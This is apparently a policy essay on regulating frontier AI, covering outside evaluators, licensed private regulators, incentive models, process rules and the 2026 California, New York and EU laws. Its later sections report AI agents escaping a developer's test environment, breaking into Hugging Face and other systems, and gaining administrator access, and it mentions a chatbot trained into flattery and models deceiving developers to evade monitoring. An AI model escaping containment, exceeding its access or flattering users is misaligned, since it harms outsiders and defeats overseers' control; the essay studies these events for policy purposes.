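Early results from Anthropic are encouraging. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated this acceleration.

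On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. It is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the decision. But an auditor in Gujarat's usual system would have been very unlikely to tell the public that its client had understated a problem.

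METR can be frank partly because its incentives differ from a commercial auditor's. It is a nonprofit whose influence depends on its reputation for independence. In the past it has accepted free access and computing credits from developers, but no fees for its evaluations. But developers control the access it needs for this work, and an evaluator that fears losing access has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an auditor that fears losing a fee.

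Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is serious, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing more about rivals can make everyone less careful. But readers have to take METR's word for its most important conclusions, and the company with the most to lose from the evidence decided which parts they could see. A government official with access to the full report could settle disputes about redactions without revealing the redacted evidence to competitors.

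Delays can matter as much as redactions. If an assessor finds a fault before OpenAI releases a model but publishes the finding a month after the release, customers will already have used the model for a month. The agreed scopes may also miss a danger that falls between two assessors' assignments. OpenAI could, however, ask two of its four assessors to examine the same question separately, which would be closer to Gujarat's rechecks than anything a single evaluator can do.

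These arrangements lack the penalties that Karpf thought essential to bank supervision. They also let developers choose their evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Private regulators with a licence

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give outside overseers much more power. In *Regulatory Markets*, they argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, while companies that write their own standards don't answer to the public. They propose that governments set the goals of regulation and license private regulators to meet them. Every AI company in a regulated field would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could set requirements, monitor the company and collect fines.

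For example, suppose a government wants to prevent terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. It would set a date by which each frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license only companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not give terrorists significant help. The panel would keep assessing the licensed companies and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

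Developers could choose their regulator and switch to another. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because any regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence. That works best when officials can measure the result, as they could by comparing the accident rates of self-driving cars under each regulator. They can't compare regulators by counting biological attacks, so for the worst dangers the panel would have to judge the quality of the testing, which brings back the measurement problem.

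Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and they describe two cases in which weak oversight of private firms ended badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark think private regulation of AI will work only if governments pay for proper supervision of the private regulators.

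Hadfield and Clark hope that supervising private regulators will be easier for a government than supervising AI companies directly. It might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report one another's failures. This is a good argument for private regulation of hiring software, which thousands of employers use, but a much weaker one for frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. The better argument for private regulators of frontier AI is that they could pay enough to attract people who would otherwise work for the developers.

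### Paying for vigilance

Private regulators need an incentive to work hard. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to explain why paying them for each violation they catch fails, even though the government would pay only for results.

In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe work, which would cost it 1 unit of profit. In the main example, a regulator with good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one without them never does. The AI companies can see how much the regulator has invested. In the cases that matter most, they work safely only if the tools are good.

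The government can then pay the regulator in one of two ways. A bounty pays it 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive", as Bova and colleagues call it, pays 1.2 for each company the regulator oversees, but the regulator loses the money if the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour.

| | Regulator invests, so companies are safe | Regulator doesn't invest, so companies are unsafe |
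|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

If a regulator is paid a bounty for catching violations, investing deters the companies from misbehaving, so the regulator catches nobody and loses money. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be no violations to report. The vigilant incentive pays the regulator 0.2 for keeping the companies safe, which makes investing worthwhile.

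Bova and colleagues then simulated many regulators and companies that gradually copied whichever strategies did best. Bounties had almost no effect on safety. Vigilant incentives led many regulators, but not all, to invest. Once companies are used to working safely, a regulator can save money by neglecting its tools, until companies notice and start cutting corners again.

The model assumes that the government always discovers what a lazy regulator missed. If the government discovered only half of the failures, a regulator that doesn't invest would keep the 1.2 half the time, for an average of 0.6, while one that invests would earn 0.2. For investment to be worthwhile, the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery must exceed the cost of the tools. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of failures. With a payment of 4, just over 25% would be enough.

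Generous payments can therefore make up for a government that misses a lot. Bova and colleagues warn that these payments also encourage regulators to slow companies down when the risks are low, but would accept that drawback where unsafe AI could do great harm to outsiders.

Gujarat's accuracy payments resembled the vigilant incentive more than the bounty. Auditors could earn the top rate for an accurate reading whether the factory was clean or dirty. If the researchers had paid for each violation, auditors would have had a reason to exaggerate pollution. Bova and colleagues leave false accusations out of their model, so the case against bounties is probably even stronger than they suggest.

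### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

Hadfield and Clark would force companies to buy oversight, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make it voluntary and reward companies that accept it. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it failed to meet the standards, or if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

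One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Gujarat's factories did this when they could, and licensing did not stop them. Ball's answer is a collective penalty. If the commission finds a private body negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified then loses its protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body that also certified careless competitors.

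How well this works depends on the amounts and probabilities involved. Suppose a strict body costs a developer $100 million a year more than a lenient one, mostly through delayed releases, and protection from lawsuits is worth $1 billion a year. The developer should choose the lenient body unless it sees more than a 10% chance that the commission will revoke the licence in a given year.

As more developers join the lenient body, it becomes more likely that one of them will cause a disaster. But the commission may also become less willing to revoke the body's licence. If most of the industry used the same body, revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, including the ones that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. Developers might reasonably conclude that a body with many members is safer to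 join.

A voluntary scheme may also attract careless developers most strongly, because a developer whose models are easy to misuse gains much more from legal protection than one that expects few lawsuits. The audits would therefore have to be strict enough to change how careless developers work. Ball would have private governance compete with the existing system of lawsuits by letting developers choose between them. Their choices would show which system they prefer, but not which is safer for everyone else.

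Ball suggests several ways to reduce these problems. A legislature could limit the protection to harms below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. It could also require the private bodies' staff to sell any shares in AI companies and limit how many of them come from the industry. These staffing rules would help keep the auditors independent, but the bodies would still need AI companies as customers.

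Gujarat's solution was to take the choice of auditor away from the companies. A commission could assign developers to private regulators at random, but that would remove most of the competition that Ball, Hadfield and Clark hope will produce better methods. As a compromise, each developer could choose its own regulator, and a rival regulator picked at random could recheck a fifth of the work. The commission would pay for the rechecks and judge any disagreement. Regulators could still compete on price, but lenient ones would lose their licences if rivals kept finding problems they had missed.

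## What is the case for regulating process?

An auditor who can't measure how dangerous a model is can still find out whether its developer looked for dangers, what it found and what it did next. For this reason, defenders of process regulation argue that a law can reduce harm by making companies search for risks and act on what they find, even if nobody knows in advance what the harm will be. Laws of this kind seem to have made American factories cleaner and fruit juice safer. It is less certain that such laws would work on AI developers, which gain so much from speed.

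### A technology too varied for fixed rules

A fixed rule treats many cases alike, so it works best when the products it covers are similar, cause similar problems and don't change much. Coglianese and Crum, who favour management-based regulation, point out that AI meets none of these conditions. A model that detects skin cancer has little in common with one that recommends films, and developers keep changing their systems, often within months.

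A badly chosen rule can make matters worse. Suppose a legislature forbids developers to use race as a variable in any AI model. A lending model could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and a developer barred from using racial data would find it hard to check whether its model treats racial groups differently.

Under a management-based rule, the developer must look for such problems itself. Coglianese and Crum cite a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. The car's human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that if the company had needed to show its safety plan to a regulator or an outside auditor, the reviewer might have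 asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved the woman. But an engineer reading a test schedule can notice a shortage of night drives without a legislator having to foresee the problem years earlier.

Coglianese and Crum call their approach a "leash", unlike the fixed "guardrails" that politicians usually ask for, and they would make the leash stronger for more dangerous systems. As a first test, a regulator could ask whether a person doing the same task would face regulation. A film recommender would need little supervision. For a system with a record of leaking private information, the regulator might need to monitor it frequently or approve its developer's plan. Coglianese and Crum would also keep fixed rules for a few problems that everyone understands.

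### What does the system maximise?

Knowing about a risk doesn't give a developer a reason to reduce it. Coglianese and Crum come closer to addressing this problem when they suggest that, before deciding what a company's plan must contain, a regulator should ask what the company wants its AI system to achieve and whether the system is trained toward that goal. The answer to the second question depends on the loss function, or more broadly on whatever score the training pushes the system to improve.

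A social media company, for example, might train its recommendation algorithm to maximise the time people spend watching, to minimise their exposure to offensive material, or to balance several aims. A regulator that knows the objective can tell whether the company wants something harmful, or wants something reasonable but has trained its system on a poor proxy. It may also find that the system has learned to do something that neither the company nor the regulator wanted.

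These questions are a good reply to the complaint that process rules ignore incentives, because companies tend to choose objectives that make money. A platform that sells advertisements has an obvious incentive to maximise watch time, and a regulator that knows this can guess where problems are likely.

The same questions would be useful for chatbots, which developers train on several rewards in turn. If developers had to explain each new reward before using it, OpenAI would have had to consider how GPT-4o could earn more thumbs-up ratings without becoming more helpful. Flattery is a fairly obvious answer. OpenAI might still have missed it, but it would have had a better chance of noticing that it had no test for flattery.

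However, requiring a company to describe its objective doesn't force the company to change it. A platform could explain accurately how it maximises watch time, list the likely harms and propose a few weak remedies. To change the platform's incentives, the regulator would need the power to reject that plan, and the platform would need to expect a penalty for ignoring an approved one.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

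Coglianese and Crum cite two studies of other industries as evidence that planning rules can reduce harm. One concerns American factories. In the early 1990s, 14 states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production and set its own goals, but the laws did not prescribe a technology or a level of emissions.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. Toxic releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, and these plants were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report from Bennear's research that regulated plants cut toxic chemicals by nearly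 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than comparable plants did.

The states chose whether to pass these laws, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. Bennear looked at changes in pollution, which accounts for some states always having been cleaner than others. But if voters in a state were becoming more worried about pollution, they might have pressed both the legislature and the factories to act.

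The records, which the plants compiled themselves for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), can also overstate how much releases fell, because a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses or makes more than a certain amount. Suppose the limit is 10,000 pounds and a plant releases a tenth of what it uses. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its releases fall by only 20 pounds, but its reported releases fall from 1,010 pounds to zero. The EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project behind Bennear's study, estimates that this effect could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law. Plants in states without planning laws can also drop below the limit, so the effect would exaggerate the benefit of planning only if plants that had to plan dropped below it more often.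 They may well have, since the laws encouraged them to use less.

The 60,000-pound figure doesn't show whether the benefit lasted. A company will probably find the cheapest savings in its first plan, leaving less for later plans. But several experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe expected the largest gains to come later, when a company next designed a product or production process. AI developers release new models every few months, so the full effect of a planning law for AI, if any, might appear much sooner.

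### Why a plan can help without a target

Requiring a company to write a plan can lead it to pollute less because planning makes it look for improvements. Coglianese and Nash explain that finding improvements takes time and money, even when they would pay for themselves. A plant manager might save money by wasting less solvent but never look into it, because the expected saving doesn't justify the search. Once the law requires the search, the manager has good reason to adopt whatever saves money.

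Customers dislike an AI model that deceives them or deletes the wrong files, so a developer that discovers such a fault will usually want to fix it. If a fault endangers only outsiders, the developer will usually gain more by working on capability, so a safety plan helps only if somebody makes the developer carry it out.

Many of the conference's participants similarly thought that the largest improvements in pollution control required heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would bring about either. They also expected less of small firms and of firms under intense global competition. Frontier developers are large enough to plan well, but they face extremely intense competition.

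Other programmes that tried to improve companies' management had mixed results. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those that adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted reported more progress than factories without one on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. Metal finishers who joined a voluntary federal programme had made many of their improvements before it began. An EPA campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston did much better, and the researchers who studied it gave much of the credit to the accompanying inspections and enforcement.

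Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies deserved more use but were too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Some twenty years later, Coglianese and Crum recommended management-based regulation as the main approach to AI. These positions are compatible because an AI regulator usually lacks the good alternative that an environmental regulator has, which is to measure what comes out of a chimney and set a limit.

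Bennear's project produced a theoretical model that supports this distinction. According to the EPA report, the model suggests that planning rules will tend to cost less than other rules for the same reduction in risk when regulated companies differ greatly, when the risk is hard to measure, when conventional rules would require the regulator to know a great deal, or when the size of the risk is uncertain. AI fits this description well, although frontier developers differ less than the uses of their models do. But when risk is hard to measure, it is also harder to tell whether a plan has worked. Planning may be the best available way to regulate AI and still work less well than it did for toxic chemicals.

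### Planning laws for fruit juice

The other study covers food safety. After a 1996 outbreak of illness from apple juice, the US Food and Drug Administration required juice makers to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Under this system, a company works out where germs or other hazards could enter its product, decides which production steps must control them, and keeps checking those steps.

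Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They applied difference-in-differences to government records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. This method compares the change in illnesses from the regulated product with the change in a comparison group, so that a general improvement in food safety isn't credited to the rule. They also found that the benefits compared well with the costs.

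Planning alone may not have prevented these illnesses. Food Safety Magazine explains that the government's advisers had recommended the planning system together with a "5-log reduction" standard, which means killing 99.999% of the relevant germs. This is a strict output rule. If juice makers had to meet it, they may have prevented many of the illnesses by killing more germs rather than by planning better.

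This makes the juice rule weaker evidence for planning alone but a good model for combining planning with a numerical standard. Planning can uncover hazards that the standard misses, and the standard keeps a company from satisfying the rule with a well-written plan while selling contaminated juice. The combination is harder to copy for AI because officials can't count a model's dangerous abilities the way they count germs in juice.

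### When companies go through the motions

The most common objection to process rules is that companies may comply only on paper. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continued oversight, companies may write their plans "in the most pro forma manner". Gujarat's factories complied this way for years, with audits that were strict in form but often false.

Officials who have the expertise to judge plans can make empty ones much harder to get away with. The National Academies describe how this works for North Sea oil and gas platforms. Britain used to regulate them mainly through detailed rules about particular hazards. After the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, the official inquiry recommended replacing that system with one in which each operator writes a "safety case" for each installation. Norway had made a similar change after a disaster in 1980.

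A safety case explains what could cause a major accident and how the operator will keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An installation can't operate without a safety case that the regulator has accepted, and the regulator judges both the quality of the analysis and whether the operator follows it. These checks make it harder for operators to treat the safety case as mere paperwork, which is a risk because most run to several hundred pages. Operators must also consult their workers' safety representatives, who are well placed to notice when the document doesn't match the actual platform.

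This takes a lot of staff. The National Academies reported in 2018 that the British regulator's offshore division employed about 125 people to oversee some 320 rigs and production facilities, while Norway's regulator employed 170 people to oversee about 140. The staff included specialists in drilling, emergency planning and human error. There are no more than ten frontier AI developers, so an American agency with 125 experts would have at least a dozen for each. The main difficulty would be hiring them, since the developers would be offering them jobs too.

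Disasters like Piper Alpha are so rare that simply counting accidents can't show how much safety cases helped. Britain also keeps the safety cases confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the regulator accepts weak ones. An AI law could improve on this by requiring each plan to be published with the dangerous details removed.

Even good inspectors find some risks easier to monitor than others. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut toxic releases by 11–15%. The programmes combined advice, grants and awards with filing fees and penalties for failing to report. The fees and penalties affected only releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An AI law would probably have a similar weakness, because a developer would take more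 care to report a serious failure that customers had seen than a dangerous ability that only its own staff knew about.

### Principles first, detailed rules later

Safety cases require good judgement from officials, and few governments have many officials who understand frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach that allows for this shortage. Governments would start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure. As they learned what worked, they would replace many of these principles with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

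Specific rules make it clear what a developer must do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new circumstances but cost more to enforce and leave developers less certain what to do. Schuett and colleagues see these as two ends of a scale. A government could choose a different point on the scale for each safety practice, and could make some requirements specific from the start.

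The proposal rests on the assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives don't match the public interest. Developers would therefore design the precautions under close supervision by regulators and independent third parties. Without that supervision, a government that adopted the principles would have little more than self-regulation.

Almost any inspector can check whether a company followed a testing protocol, but it takes an expert to judge whether a model is "safe and secure". Regulators would therefore need the most expertise in the proposal's early years, when they have the least. Schuett and colleagues respond that governments should urgently build expertise. They also assume that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This is plausible. A fire inspector, for example, can notice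 that an evacuation plan omits the top floor without knowing how to design the building.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that skilled outsiders can judge a developer in this way, since METR found fault with the company's risk report without building frontier models. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and a regulator would need the legal power to demand it.

If officials move from principles to detailed rules based on what the leading developers already do, those developers will comply at almost no extra cost, while a newcomer may have to rebuild its whole testing process. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, but a start-up without a large legal department might not be able to. Regulators could reduce both problems by consulting smaller companies and by accepting any precaution that works as well as the usual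 one.

### Regulating the company

Whether compliance costs favour large companies depends heavily on which companies the law covers. If paperwork and testing cost $10 million a year, they would take up 1% of a $1 billion research budget and all of a $10 million one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would exempt small companies entirely. Their sample law would impose the duties on any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The figure is only an illustration, but any similar threshold would leave most start-ups alone and let officials concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Compliance costs would then be unlikely to protect those companies from small rivals, which wouldn't have to pay them.

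Ball and Ramakrishnan's more fundamental reason to regulate companies instead of models is that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful new training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such things. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Under a law that had regulators examine each model separately, they could miss the danger.

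Some proponents of regulating process compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its mistakes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on how the developer keeps monitoring it, updating it and defending it against attacks.

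Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, a developer that keeps making small changes to an old one can dispute when the next report is due. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest reports at regular intervals instead, plus an extra one before any decision likely to make the developer's systems much more capable or dangerous.

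This approach suits the problem of incentives quite well, because companies decide when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. A regulator with authority over the whole company could ask what its executives earn bonuses for, as well as what its models maximise. One measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing it, is a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Such an officer might argue for caution when the company decides whether to release a model, provided that the officer's own pay didn't depend on the release.

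A spending threshold has two weaknesses. The first is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a trick would be obvious. The second, harder problem is that a small company could build something dangerous cheaply, which becomes more likely as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They would keep the special rules for frontier companies and invest heavily in making essential services more resistant to attack.

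### Collecting the evidence for later laws

People still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this disagreement as a reason to regulate frontier AI now. They think one of the main purposes of doing so, and arguably the most important, is to help the public and the government find out how serious the risks are. Some people conclude instead that governments should wait for better evidence, but developers hold most of the relevant information, and waiting won't make them publish it.

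The history of pollution control supports this argument. A 1986 law required American factories to report their toxic releases to a public database, but didn't order them to release less. Without those reports, Bennear could hardly have compared 31,000 plants, and states would know much less about whether their planning laws worked. Minor and Parrett also depended on government records of food poisoning. Researchers can judge AI laws this way only if somebody starts collecting comparable records before the laws change.

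Those records need to be collected carefully, because an AI law that required reports only above some limit could produce trends as misleading as those in the Massachusetts figures.

Reporting rules also help with an objection from Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that many proposals suffer from "regulatory mismatch", where companies could comply fully without much reducing the harm that worried the legislature. Their main example is biological weapons. In 2023, researchers reported that within an hour, chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify possible pandemic viruses and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers. If so, they reasoned, restricting chatbots might achieve less than controlling the laboratories and suppliers that a terrorist would need.

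Models have improved so much since then that the comparison with Wikipedia is weak evidence of what a frontier model could add today. But the general objection is sound, and it applies to some process rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, under serious consideration until March 2025, that would have required impact assessments and risk plans whenever AI influenced decisions in areas such as employment. The bill would have produced a lot of paperwork on uses of AI that pose very little danger. For example, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

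Guha and colleagues say legislators should ask whether compliance is feasible and whether it is reasonably likely to reduce the harm at an acceptable cost. The Texas bill does badly on the second question. A duty on a few frontier developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons, and to report the results, does better. The government has a reason to restrict a model if the tests show that it adds a lot to what a library offers, and can turn its attention to laboratories if the model adds little. A planning rule can also correct a mismatch that a fixed rule would preserve, because the company has to revise its plan when it finds that the danger lies elsewhere.

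Guha and colleagues stress that disclosure works only if an agency has enough technical expertise to know what to ask for and to verify the answers. A developer that chooses its own tests can publish only the favorable results, as some did with their Chatbot Arena scores.

A badly designed law could discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if regulation applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Fining developers for every danger they reported would have the same effect. A law meant to produce evidence should therefore penalise developers for skipping tests or hiding results, and require them to deal with any dangers they find. It could also protect employees who report that their company skipped a test. Coglianese and Crum note that aviation already has a system for anonymously reporting pilots who seem dangerous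 or impaired.

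## What have the frontier AI laws changed so far?

The first laws for frontier developers have produced new documents and given regulators somewhat more information, but it is hard to find a decision to delay or change a model that clearly resulted from them. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August. A serious accident in July 2026 has already tested the laws, and California officials said that theirs did not require a report of it.

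### Four similar laws

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have relied mainly on process regulation for frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

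California's law, SB 53, makes the largest developers publish such a framework and follow it. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in Illinois and New York (the RAISE Act). The table compares the EU's rules with those of California and New York.

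| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties for the largest developers | Document models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents |
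| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules have two levels. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers of the most advanced models must also tell the Commission when they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission says most of them have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this.

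The penalties differ much more than the duties. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

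California's fines are tiny compared with what a developer could gain by breaking the law. If rushing a release could gain a developer $2 billion, it would take 2,000 violations of SB 53, each caught and fined $1 million, to cancel the gain. A small fine can still hurt a company, because a ruling that it broke a safety law would worry its customers and help people who want to sue it. But those effects depend on how customers and other courts react, which the state doesn't control.

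### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

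Many of the complaint's claims about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations, but OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had also hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

These accidents show that safety testing can itself cause harm. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it can attack computer networks, and California says OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. A law that required more tests of dangerous capabilities without addressing how developers contain the models could therefore cause more break-ins.

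Much of the harm also fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. California argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which describes an externality.

### Why SB 53 did not cover it

State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definitions make this easy to believe. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" and recognises four kinds:

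- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

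A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the published accounts mention no injuries. The last kind of incident is the most open to dispute, because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just exploited weak security, and on what the test was meant to provoke.

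This is a serious gap in a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. Aviation regulators ask for reports of near misses because crashes are too rare for them to learn enough from. SB 53 mostly requires reports after someone has been hurt, so the state will hear about few near misses. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents. If officials keep their reading of the law, the office does not have to include the Hugging Face attack in the first summary.

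In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents in which a model acted without a user's request and made a disaster demonstrably more likely. Wiener now says the state should have gone with the original draft.

Wiener is probably right about reporting, because telling officials about an accident is a very small burden for a large developer. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill would have required a written safety plan, but California alleges that OpenAI already had internal policies on safe testing and did not follow them.

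SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This duty fits the accident somewhat better, but the summary will reveal a weak test environment only if the developer has noticed the weakness. California says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out.

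### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The incentives help explain it. After the attack, OpenAI would have to spend more on containing its models whatever the law required, because customers and officials were watching. A stronger law would make its rivals do the same.

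OpenAI may also have had less flattering motives for requesting more regulation. It may have wanted protection from smaller rivals, although SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts them from most of the law's requirements. It may also have expected an investigation and wanted to look cooperative. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the request to the attack, but the timing fits all of these motives equally well.

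OpenAI's answers to investigators are better evidence than its statements to the press. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Lawyers often advise companies under investigation to disclose as little as possible, so this doesn't prove that the August request was insincere. But OpenAI could have given officials much more information about its accidents without waiting for an amendment to SB 53.

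### California goes to court

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and repeatedly put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information. In one case, agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself.

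The most important number in the complaint comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been trivial, and California complains that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. Even so, that many losses of control suggest a recurring fault in how OpenAI runs its tests, which a regulator would want to know about well before one of them leads to an attack on another company.

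SB 53 contributed little to the lawsuit. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than frontier AI and cover all kinds of businesses. Bonta could have brought much the same case without SB 53. Attorneys general in states without a frontier AI law could also pressure OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded answers from the company, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

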